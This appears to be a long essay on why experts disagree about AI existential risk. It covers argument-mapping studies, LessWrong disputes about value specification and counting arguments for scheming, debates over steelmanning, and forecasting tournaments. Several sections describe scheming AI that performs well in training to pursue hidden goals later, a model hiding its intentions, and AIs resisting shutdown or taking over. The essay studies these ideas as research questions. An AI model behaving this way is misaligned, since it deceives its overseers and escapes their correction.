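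| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | An AI that rewrites itself can store code elsewhere, so nobody can guarantee its behavior (Yampolskiy) | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | People's own AI assistants will be at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them (LeCun) | 11% | 26% |
| Factual | Countermeasures have followed past technological breakthroughs (LeCun) | 39% | 19% |
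| Evaluative | Human extinction is unacceptable (both) | 17% | 11% |
| Definitional | Controlling superintelligence forever is like building a "perpetual safety machine" (Yampolskiy) | 5% | 4% |

The two camps therefore seem to disagree much more about how AI works and what it will do than about what is good. By contrast, evaluative premises made up 30% of the root disagreements in the podcast's debate about AI and human relationships.

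In the first version, Koçak and colleagues sorted the causal disagreements on existential risk into 63 questions and then into 12 themes. In every theme, they saw a tension between two views of AI. On one view, people design AI and can make it safe with better engineering and rules. On the other, AI emerges from a process nobody fully controls, so dangerous surprises are likely. LeCun thinks people can control AI's behavior through design, while Yampolskiy says that modern AI comes out of training its makers barely understand. The checkpoints argument fits the design view because its premise is that people decide what gets built.

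This tension is the researchers' interpretation of the themes, not something the models counted, but it fits the disagreement between MIRI and its critics well. The percentages are less reliable because the comparison pairs each optimistic conclusion with nearly every pessimistic one, so a guest who drew several conclusions about extinction affects the totals much more than a guest who drew one. The guests are also a narrow group. In the first version, about 88% were men, and academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk. A survey of people who think focusing on extinction distracts from present harms might find more disagreement about values.

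### Whose premises are the implicit ones?

People rarely state every step of an argument aloud, so the models assumed that each speaker meant to be coherent and filled the gaps with premises marked "implicit". In the revised version, 76% of conclusions depend on at least one implicit premise.

Some of the models' additions are harmless. Yampolskiy said that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. The models added that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and he would almost certainly agree.

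The reconstruction of the argument made by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent optimist, leaves more room for doubt. The models marked six of its ten premises as implicit. One of the ten resembles Müller and Cannon's point that an AI can't be brilliant enough to take over and still too limited to question its goal. One disagreement the models found between Andreessen and Yudkowsky was over whether the case for risk is coherent and open to refutation. The researchers classified this disagreement as evaluative, so the category covers standards of argument as well as morals.

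An argument with a missing premise can be repaired in many ways. In the first version, LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, so doom scenarios are implausible. The models added the premise that these scenarios assume intelligence leads to domination. LeCun may believe this about his opponents, but it is false of anyone who relies on instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a desire for power. A more charitable repair would add the premise that an AI with no drive to dominate will let people correct it. That would make LeCun's argument stronger, and his opponents would need a different reply.

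Differences between the two versions of the study also suggest that many implicit premises come from the analyst. In the first version, about 96% of the chains of reasoning contained an implicit premise, compared with 76% of conclusions in the second. The share of moral or evaluative premises that speakers had left unstated fell from more than 90% to 43%. Most of the interviews were the same, so changes in the procedure probably explain most of the difference. Even the account of the main disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy changed, from a factual dispute over whether anyone can control advanced AI to one over forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from failures.

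This matters most for the finding about values. If a speaker never states their values, the models are likely to supply a premise nearly everyone accepts, such as that the destruction of humanity is bad, and two speakers given that premise cannot disagree about it. They might still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for a cure for cancer, but the models would find that disagreement only if the speakers' words suggested it. Evaluative premises made up 1% of the root disagreements about existential risk in the first version and 11% in the second. Disagreements about causes were the most common in both versions, so that part of the finding looks solid, but the exact share for values deserves little weight.

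The human coders found the reconstructions reasonable, but the speakers took no part in the study. An implicit premise belongs to a speaker only if they would accept it when asked, so these premises are the analyst's guesses until someone asks the speakers.

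## Why do people reject the strongest version others make of their view?

When Alexander disowned Pinker's "perfect omniscience", he rejected a weakened version of his own argument. People also reject versions that a critic has tried to make clearer or stronger. Three disputes on LessWrong show how this happens, and in two of them enough old text survives to check who was right about what people had said.

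### Understanding values, specifying them and caring about them

After OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong about alignment. They thought MIRI had expected AI to have trouble understanding human values, and GPT-4 seemed to understand them well. Matthew Barnett, later one of the founders of Mechanize, thought this was a strawman. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) offered a different account of what Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger had believed. He said they had expected two things to be hard:

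1. Specifying human values, which means producing an explicit function that says how good any outcome is, about as accurately as an ordinary person could.
2. Getting an AI to care about that function and try to maximize it.

Barnett argued that GPT-4 had come close to solving the first problem. An AI that only understands values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 usually gives a reasonable answer when asked whether an outcome is good. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He concluded that the three should now consider alignment somewhat easier than they used to.

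Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting something into an AI's preferences, and the complexity of human values made that harder. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them if anyone could build it, but rough bearings are not the reason no one can.

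Bensinger argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about people will probably reason badly about economics too, so training against one fault helps with the other, but an AI that doesn't value human welfare can still be an excellent economist. A commenter objected that training can also punish bad preferences if developers include enough examples of good behavior. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi, although its developers want it to maximize diamonds. If it believes that making diamonds is the best way to get what it wants, it will behave in training exactly like the AI they intended.

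Barnett complained that Yudkowsky was answering "a stock character", someone who says MIRI expected AI not to understand people. Barnett had explicitly denied saying this, and he later put a note at the top of his post asking readers not to draw that claim from it. Each side believed the other had misstated its view. A reader then guessed that Barnett was talking about an explicit function people can use, and that Yudkowsky was treating this as the same as understanding. Barnett called this summary reasonably accurate.

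Each side can find some support in the old texts. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until a chosen event happens. You want your mother out of a burning building, so you ask for her to be far from its center, and the device throws her out. If you add a button to press when you regret a wish, a burning beam crushes you before you can reach it. The story is plainly about failing to specify what you want. Bensinger granted that it assumes a device that is bad at language, but said the point doesn't depend on this, because a device that could hold a conversation would still need the right goal.

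In a 2017 talk that Barnett quoted, Soares used the example of the broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it only to fill a cauldron. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. He also said that most of the critical work lay in designing a good way for AI to learn values and connecting the result to the part of the system that acts. These two tasks are close to Barnett's two problems.

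MIRI's research agenda from the same period supports both sides within a few sentences. It warns, as Yudkowsky said, that a system must pursue the intended goals as well as be smart enough to figure them out. It also calls writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible". Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* supports both readings too, depending on the version. One abstract warns that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". Another, which Soares quoted in reply to Barnett, warns instead that a machine might understand its designers' intentions and still not act as they intended.

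Barnett was right that MIRI had treated specification as a real problem, though MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. The larger question is how much of the difficulty specification accounted for. Soares guessed that being able to aim an AI at any chosen target is at least 80% of the problem. If so, solving specification completely would remove at most a fifth of it, and he could accept Barnett's history while remaining nearly as pessimistic.

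MIRI did misjudge when AI would become good at language. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does so early. But this early progress makes alignment look easier only if skill with language helps to align AI, which Bensinger doubted.

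The two sides still disagree about whether GPT-4's answers count as a specification of human values. One of Barnett's critics observed that a short program could also "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good". Others replied that a stranger on the phone is too slow and lacks the context, while a language model can share the AI's understanding of the situation. Soares thought that neither GPT-4 nor most people could state human values in a form that is safe to give to a superintelligent optimizer. Jenner and Treutlein illustrated this problem with tampered sensors. Barnett considered Soares's standard unreasonably high, and higher than the one Yudkowsky's essay implied.

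A year later, Barnett had not changed his mind but thought he had been careless with his language. One reviewer called the post extremely important but "not well executed" and said the discussion had essentially failed to make progress.

### What should a counting argument count?

The second dispute is about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue hidden goals later. In a report on the subject, Carlsmith set out a "strict" counting argument for expecting it:

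> A schemer can do well in training with almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now will help it get what it wants, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals. So more schemers than non-schemers would do well in training, and, other things equal, training will produce a schemer.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) replied with a parody of the counting argument. A network that has learned its training examples could do almost anything on new ones, and there are far more ways to get the new ones wrong than right. By the same logic, training should produce networks that fail on new examples, but they usually succeed.

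They worked this out for a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which is about 430 million digits long. The network trained on only 992 problems. Nearly all the assignments that get those 992 right get most of the others wrong, yet the network learned to add. Networks that fail on new problems can also exist, since other researchers deliberately made some that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data.

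Belrose and Pope said both arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely unless there is a reason to favor one. The rule gives contradictory answers depending on how someone divides the possibilities. For example, it makes any event 50% likely if the only options are that it happens and that it doesn't. They concluded that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI was perhaps 0.1% or less.

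Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had made a counting argument in a talk, replied that it is never sound to count functions, meaning complete patterns of answers. He would instead count the ways to build each function. Suppose a program is a string of 30 bits. If 10 bits are enough to specify a function, the other 20 can be anything, so about a million strings (2²⁰) produce it. If specifying it takes 20 bits, only about a thousand strings (2¹⁰) do. A simple function therefore gets much more weight than any one complicated function. The rule for addition is far simpler than a long list of arbitrary answers, so this kind of count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add.

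The researcher Steven Byrnes later explained how the corrected count could still favor schemers. Writing "The goal is" followed by whatever happens to be in the computer's memory takes less space than writing "The goal is helpfulness". Whether the memory contains "aardvark" or "abacus", the system would behave well in training to get what it wants later. But this assumes the AI can already plan ahead and deceive people. Byrnes agreed that if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting adds almost nothing. He also granted that deception takes more computation than honesty, which is some evidence against scheming.

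Belrose and Pope attacked the strict version of the argument, which they quoted from Carlsmith's report. But after reading a draft of their essay, Carlsmith told them he found a "hazy" version more compelling. In that version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He had admitted that this version was "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope discussed it briefly and said the same parody refutes it.

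It is less clear what Hubinger had argued originally. In his talk he spoke of the number of "bits" needed to specify a schemer, which suggests he was counting programs. But even a commenter who defended this reading found the written versions of the argument very hand-wavy. Another was frustrated at being told that valid counting arguments existed when nobody would link to one. People also kept using the simple version. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, the short answer to why an AI would steer toward anything other than what it was trained to pursue is "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

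Belrose and Pope refuted an argument that people really make, but not the best one. A reviewer who had given their essay a "very grudging +9" lowered the score to +1 after reading Byrnes's comment. The reviewer still wondered what counting possibilities adds once they are weighted by simplicity. Suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but you can still be confident that the chance of heads is close to 60%.

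The reviewer also cited an experiment in which an AI playing a video game learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training episodes fixed the problem, although countless stranger rules would also have fit the new examples. An opponent replied that unwanted outcomes still greatly outnumber wanted ones under any reasonable estimate of what training favors. Nobody has done this calculation for a real system, so the dispute remains open.

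The 0.1% figure is harder to defend than the parody. Refuting an argument for scheming only removes one reason to expect it. Belrose and Pope did give some evidence against scheming, but they left the details for a later post. For example, they said networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, while a schemer has to change its behavior drastically in response to a subtle cue. A commenter observed that job applicants and politicians often misrepresent themselves to get ahead, which is a reason to take scheming seriously that doesn't depend on counting. Another is that the model in Anthropic's 2025 experiment began hiding its intentions.

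### Nine sentences about optimists

In the third dispute, a writer worried about AI restated the optimists. The writer had posted a "model" of an optimistic view and disagreed with every sentence of it, then answered the sentences one by one in *Knocking Down My AI Optimist Strawman*. The nine sentences come to roughly this:

> AI will soon surpass people in every way, and its influence so far is basically fine. Developers train AI on human culture, so people can control it with instructions, examples and ratings, whereas early pessimists expected it to become an agent without much human help. If that control isn't enough, researchers can read and steer what happens inside the networks. Worrying about extinction is dangerous because it makes people want to regulate AI by force, and pessimists invent unfalsifiable stories to justify this.

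A commenter asked why the writer had made a strawman instead of a steelman, which would represent real optimists better and be easier for them to engage with. The writer answered that "Strawman and steelman arguments are the same thing", and that calling it a strawman keeps people from overestimating its value. The commenter replied that intensifiers such as "clearly" and "in every way" made the strawman's first sentence needlessly hard to agree with, and that the writer's own rebuttal was much more nuanced. The writer then made the rebuttal more forceful.

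The writer's answer is partly right. Critics invent both strawmen and steelmen, so neither shows what anyone believes. But refuting a good steelman gives you some reason to think the position itself is wrong, whereas a better version of the position may survive if you only refute a strawman.

The writer quoted no optimists, so readers have to compare the nine sentences with what optimists have written elsewhere. The complaint about unfalsifiable stories resembles one made by Barnett and colleagues. The first sentence would not suit Narayanan and Kapoor, because they don't expect AI to surpass people in everything any time soon. The nine sentences also leave out one of the optimists' main arguments. Belrose and Pope had written that each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next, even when the systems become superhuman. This is a direct reply to one of the writer's best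 objections, that human examples and ratings are least useful when AI does things beyond human understanding.

The writer also partly agreed with some of the sentences. One says that pessimists wanted to build an AI that would take absolute power, and the writer called concern about such ambitions "extremely valid". Another is about regulating AI by force, and the writer replied that every norm is ultimately backed by force, which is why there are police and armies. An optimist could accept this and still object to using force against AI developers. It is unclear whether any optimist would accept all nine sentences.

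### How a steelman goes wrong

Critics who repair an argument tend to add premises of their own. Carlsmith doesn't claim in his hazy argument that all the ways to become a schemer are equally likely, but Belrose and Pope added that premise and then refuted it. One Effective Altruism Forum user observed that people often treat a steelman as the version they agree with most, when it should be the strongest. The steelman can then sound condescending, as if people who hold the view needed help finding a sane reason for it.

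Repairing an argument can also weaken its conclusion. The strict counting argument is meant to show that training will probably produce a schemer, while the hazy version supports only giving that possibility significant weight. The hazy version is easier to defend, but a pessimist who considers scheming the default outcome would not accept it as a full statement of their view, just as Soares did not accept Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

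Combining several people's views may produce a position that none of them holds. The nine sentences combine optimists' views in this way. Barnett was more careful, acknowledging that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger each had their own views, though he then treated them as a group. When he restated his point a year later, he described what people on LessWrong commonly believed around 2015. That description may be fairer, but no single person can confirm or reject it.

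The hardest mistake to detect is updating an old argument without saying so, and people can do this to their own arguments. Yudkowsky later added a disclaimer to his essay about wishes, and one reviewer of Barnett's post found the disclaimer implausible because it denied that the story was a parable about AI. The reviewer suspected that the whole community had changed its mind between 2007 and 2023 and that some people had not noticed. Soares anticipated this charge and recalled predicting to staff at an AI company, in 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. If he remembered correctly, he held his current view before GPT-4 came out. But he made that prediction years after the disputed texts were written, so it doesn't establish what he meant by them.

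### Is steelmanning worth doing?

A year before his dispute with Barnett, Bensinger (2022) argued in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* that steelmanning is a useful skill but not one that people should bring to most arguments, even with someone they strongly disagree with. He preferred civility and trying to pass the ideological Turing test. He worried that, in practice, answering the best arguments against your view is hard to separate from changing the subject whenever someone makes a claim you find implausible. A commenter replied that changing the subject this way is usually helpful, because even very technical people often don't state their claims precisely enough to take literally.

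The dispute over human values supports Bensinger. Much of it went into correcting claims that nobody had made, which a short exchange before publication might have prevented. Rohin Shah had such an exchange when he summarized a debate involving Yudkowsky for a newsletter. He sent Yudkowsky a draft that described one line of reasoning as Yudkowsky's "main argument", and Yudkowsky asked people to stop calling things that unless he had done so himself. It took only a couple of emails to catch this mistake about emphasis, which a reader would probably never notice.

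*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a reply to Bensinger, takes the opposite position. The best reason to agree is that the danger from AI doesn't depend on what anyone meant in 2007. If an opponent's argument is bad, learning to imitate it perfectly teaches you about the opponent but very little about AI. Barnett himself wrote that MIRI's current arguments matter far more than its old ones. For example, anyone estimating the chance of scheming should address the corrected counting argument, even if Hubinger never had it in mind during his talk, because it is better than the argument Belrose and Pope refuted.

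In the discussion of *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, one reader asked how anyone can steelman ideas they don't understand, which would make passing the ideological Turing test a prerequisite. It isn't strictly a prerequisite, because you can find a better argument for a conclusion without knowing why someone else believes it, but you can't then say that the argument is theirs. A commenter on *In favor of steelmanning*, who teaches undergraduates to read charitably, had basically never stopped during a conversation to choose between the two methods. That seems normal for conversation, but someone writing an essay has time to choose and to tell readers which parts of an argument are new.

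The choice should depend on the essay's purpose. Barnett wanted to change three particular people's minds, so he needed an account of their reasoning that they would accept. Belrose and Pope wanted to show that scheming is very unlikely, so they needed to answer the strongest argument for it, whoever had made it.

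## What happened when skeptics and concerned experts argued for eight weeks?

Barnett published his account of MIRI's views before hearing the objections. The Forecasting Research Institute instead put skeptics and concerned experts in touch first, asked them to argue and explain each other's views, and recorded their forecasts at the start and the end.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's first attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June through October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which people refined their own forecasts and reasons by working with a team.

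Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute needed another way to reward careful work. It used "reciprocal scoring", in which people gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored well if those predictions were accurate. The institute also offered prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast better.

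In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
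| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. But the concerned camp's estimates start at around 10%, so the tournament did not really pit that camp against the skeptics.

The two groups disagreed about how dangerous advanced AI would be as well as when it will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked people to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI can fully substitute for human labor. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. But both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to avoid existential risks. A superforecaster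 who put the chance of extinction at 0.38% could still think that the world spends too little on preventing it.

Such small estimates may depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds rather than percentages. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited this result and asked whether the same effect might explain high estimates of AI risk. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the institute's researchers, but that it probably mattered less for people who already had views on the subject or were used to working with probabilities. Nobody had tested this on the tournament's participants.

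The tournament also changed few people's minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if participants had been sifting evidence methodically. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events won't soon embarrass them by proving them wrong. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

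The second finding suggests that worried people mostly talk to one another. The first is weaker evidence of bias because, under the basic case, nothing terrible happens until AI is much more capable. Anyone who believed it for good reasons would also make ordinary forecasts for the near future and extreme ones for later. The lack of feedback shields a skeptic who says 0.38% from correction as much as it does a pessimist who says 50%.

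### "People who make robot arms"

Many readers had a simpler explanation, that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) collected some of these complaints. Alexander suspected that many participants had not really come across the case for AI extinction. He wondered whether this was true even of the AI experts, since some of them might work on robot arms. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb the case. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also blamed himself, because he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI was hype, and he was not ready to argue with them.

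Other participants described practical problems in comments on the institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten their own reasoning. Most of the dozen people on their team used anonymous usernames. Another participant said they had often learned things and changed their views in conversation, but could not remember doing so in a comment thread. They had wanted to set up calls. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

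The complaint about missing arguments is only partly right. The teams' written summaries, which Hadshar condensed, include several parts of the basic case: an AI might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, might use up resources that humans need, or might improve itself until it found a way to kill everyone. Another worry was that AI systems might fight each other for resources, with humans as collateral damage. Other forecasters argued that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. However, a line in a team's summary doesn't show that every member had thought the argument through.

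### The 2023 exchange

By the time Alexander and McCluskey wrote in July 2023, the institute had run a second project, mainly to find out why people disagree so strongly about long-run AI risk and partly to test whether more engagement would bring the two sides closer. Open Philanthropy funded the project, which ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023 with only 22 people, half of them skeptical and half concerned.

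The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. Each had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the researchers or other participants with good reasoning and a collaborative manner. Some disliked being called skeptics, and one, under the alias Blake, considered himself "risk concerned" despite his low forecast. The institute began its search for the concerned group with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew about AI. It wanted people who would probably put the risk above 10% and could explain why. Several members of the concerned group had strong public records of short-term forecasting.

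This selection makes it less surprising that few people changed their views. The skeptics had already finished a long tournament on existential risk with estimates below 1%, so the institute was recruiting people the arguments had not yet persuaded. Others trusted the concerned participants to present the case for worry, a role that someone with serious doubts would not usually have. Many AI researchers are somewhere between the two camps, so a random sample of them might have changed their views more.

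Before the discussions, the skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series "The Most Important Century" and other material on AI risk recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. Most also attended three one-hour question sessions with experts on AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no similar introduction to skeptical arguments for the concerned group. The exchange was therefore a good test of whether the best arguments would make skeptics worry more, but a weaker test of the complaint that worried experts rarely hear from thoughtful skeptics.

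Most of the debate took place on a private online forum. Moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other camp. The two were asked to summarize each other's views, then looked for cruxes, especially events before 2030 that would change their forecasts. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long. Each person had about four calls over the eight weeks, and so spent only about four hours talking directly to an opponent.

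The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. The median skeptic worked 80 hours in total, the paid maximum, and the median concerned participant worked 31, closer to the minimum. The skeptics had extra reading, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. In its summary of the project, the institute adds that the skeptics were more likely to meet deadlines and answered email well, and it wonders whether the two camps differ in personality as well as in their views on AI.

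Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The definition was strict. Either humanity goes extinct, or it suffers an "unrecoverable collapse", which means one of two things:

- the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100
- the human population stays below one million for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100

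A future in which AI runs everything and eight billion people live comfortably without any say would not count as a catastrophe in these forecasts. It probably would in Carlsmith's report, so his estimate and these forecasts don't measure the same thing.

### How far the forecasts moved

| | | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
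| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Almost all the movement in percentage points was on the concerned side, but each median changed by a fifth of its starting value. The change does not look large by either measure. The concerned median was 250 times the skeptical one at the start and still about 170 times at the end.

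Whether the skeptics' forecasts rose or fell overall is unclear, because their mean forecast fell while their median rose. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed a forecast only to correct a typo. Among the concerned experts, six lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

The medians don't show how much individual forecasts varied. At the end, the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant was at 2.4%, so their forecasts nearly matched. At the start, the skeptics' highest forecast was 30 million times their lowest, though it is hard to know what anyone means by a one-in-a-billion chance.

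The strict definition accounts for some of the gap but not most of it. The skeptics might have given low estimates because they thought a few people would survive anything, so the institute also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The skeptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's was 32%.

### Why the concerned moved

Events outside the debate seem to explain part of the concerned group's modest shift toward the skeptics. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and people who had never taken the danger seriously were starting to discuss it.

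Three of the group's 11 members lowered their forecasts at least partly because they had become more optimistic about society's response to AI risk. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because the change in public opinion made a slowdown or halt more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and now expected the EU and the US to adopt rules that would make a real difference. Their forecasts fell by a total of 38 percentage points, compared with about 51 for the whole group (11 people × 4.6 points). These three people therefore accounted for about three quarters of the group's total fall, and the first alone accounted for more than half of it.

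Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arrived, which a skeptic might have brought up in discussion. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that would not meet the definition of one, so this person may not have become more optimistic about the future. The last gave no reason.

The exchange may still have influenced the three who cited policy. Skeptics had argued that people would notice the danger and respond, and the third participant's deeper thinking about regulation could have started in a conversation with one of them. But the news of that spring would have reached these people anyway. Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group of similar experts who did not take part, so they could not subtract the effect of the news, and nobody can tell whether the discussions contributed two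 points to the change or none.

### What a failure to move can show

Rosenberg and colleagues call the project's results "moderate evidence" against the idea that the camps disagree because they haven't engaged with each other. That seems about right. The disagreement barely changed, even though it got far more attention than most disagreements about AI risk. The participants worked for dozens of hours and could summarize each other's main arguments fairly well.

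A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary drew a stronger conclusion against the concerned side. The commenter wrote that if an argument can't persuade a group of smart people with good forecasting records, that is very strong evidence that it isn't good enough to overcome the usual doubts about long, complicated arguments. The commenter added that the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, whereas people who work on AI safety may like to believe that they are among the most important people in history. The commenter would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had all raised their estimates to 1% or 2%, even if the concerned group's estimates had remained far higher.

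This argument has some force, because the skeptics were willing to read a great deal of material from the other side and their median still finished close to where it started. But it relies on their forecasting records, which superforecasters earned mostly on questions that resolved within two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be settled. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress on four measures, and the superforecasters did worse, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. Forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions had no clear relation to how likely they thought any of the long-term disasters were.

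Those results weaken the case for treating the skeptics' lack of movement as the conclusion of better judges. They don't show that the experts are right about extinction, since someone can be right about a mathematics benchmark and wrong about whether AI will kill anyone. Caution is also warranted because hearing a familiar argument again gives people no reason to change their forecasts. By April 2023 the skeptics had heard at least the outline of the case for risk, and the concerned experts had presumably heard the common objections.

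### Scientists who worked with their opponents

The institute called the 2023 project an adversarial collaboration. In a typical one, scientists with conflicting theories design a study together and agree in advance which results would support each side. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked people who had done this what it was like. They wrote to 87 scholars from 18 projects, mostly in psychology and economics, and heard back from 29, representing 13 projects.

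About 34% of respondents said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave an answer the researchers classed as complicated. For example, some said they now knew when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. One said of the effect on people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." Nobody reported that the results had favored their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough.

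These figures are probably too optimistic. Everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one, and people whose collaborations collapsed in anger didn't answer. Isch and colleagues also relied on what people remembered about their beliefs and didn't measure those beliefs before and after. Philip Tetlock, who co-authored the survey, has long advocated the method and worked on both of the institute's projects.

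The scientists may seem more open-minded than the forecasters because the two studies measured change differently. In the 2023 exchange, 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts for reasons other than a typing mistake. If asked afterward whether they had updated, a third or more might well have said yes, and the project would have looked about as successful as the scientists'. But someone who goes from 21% to 18% has changed their mind only a little, which leaves the dispute almost unchanged.

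The scientists, unlike the forecasters, could also run an experiment, and several said its findings had changed their views. Nobody can run an experiment to settle whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The forecasters could only discuss existing evidence and watch the news, and when their views changed, it was mostly because of the news.

### An hour at Harvard

By at least one measure, a public event in March 2026 changed more minds in about an hour than the exchange did in eight weeks. Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin also wrote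 the paper on the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

About 180 people came, and 89 filled in the survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The mean rose by only about six points, to 56.9%, although the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

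The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

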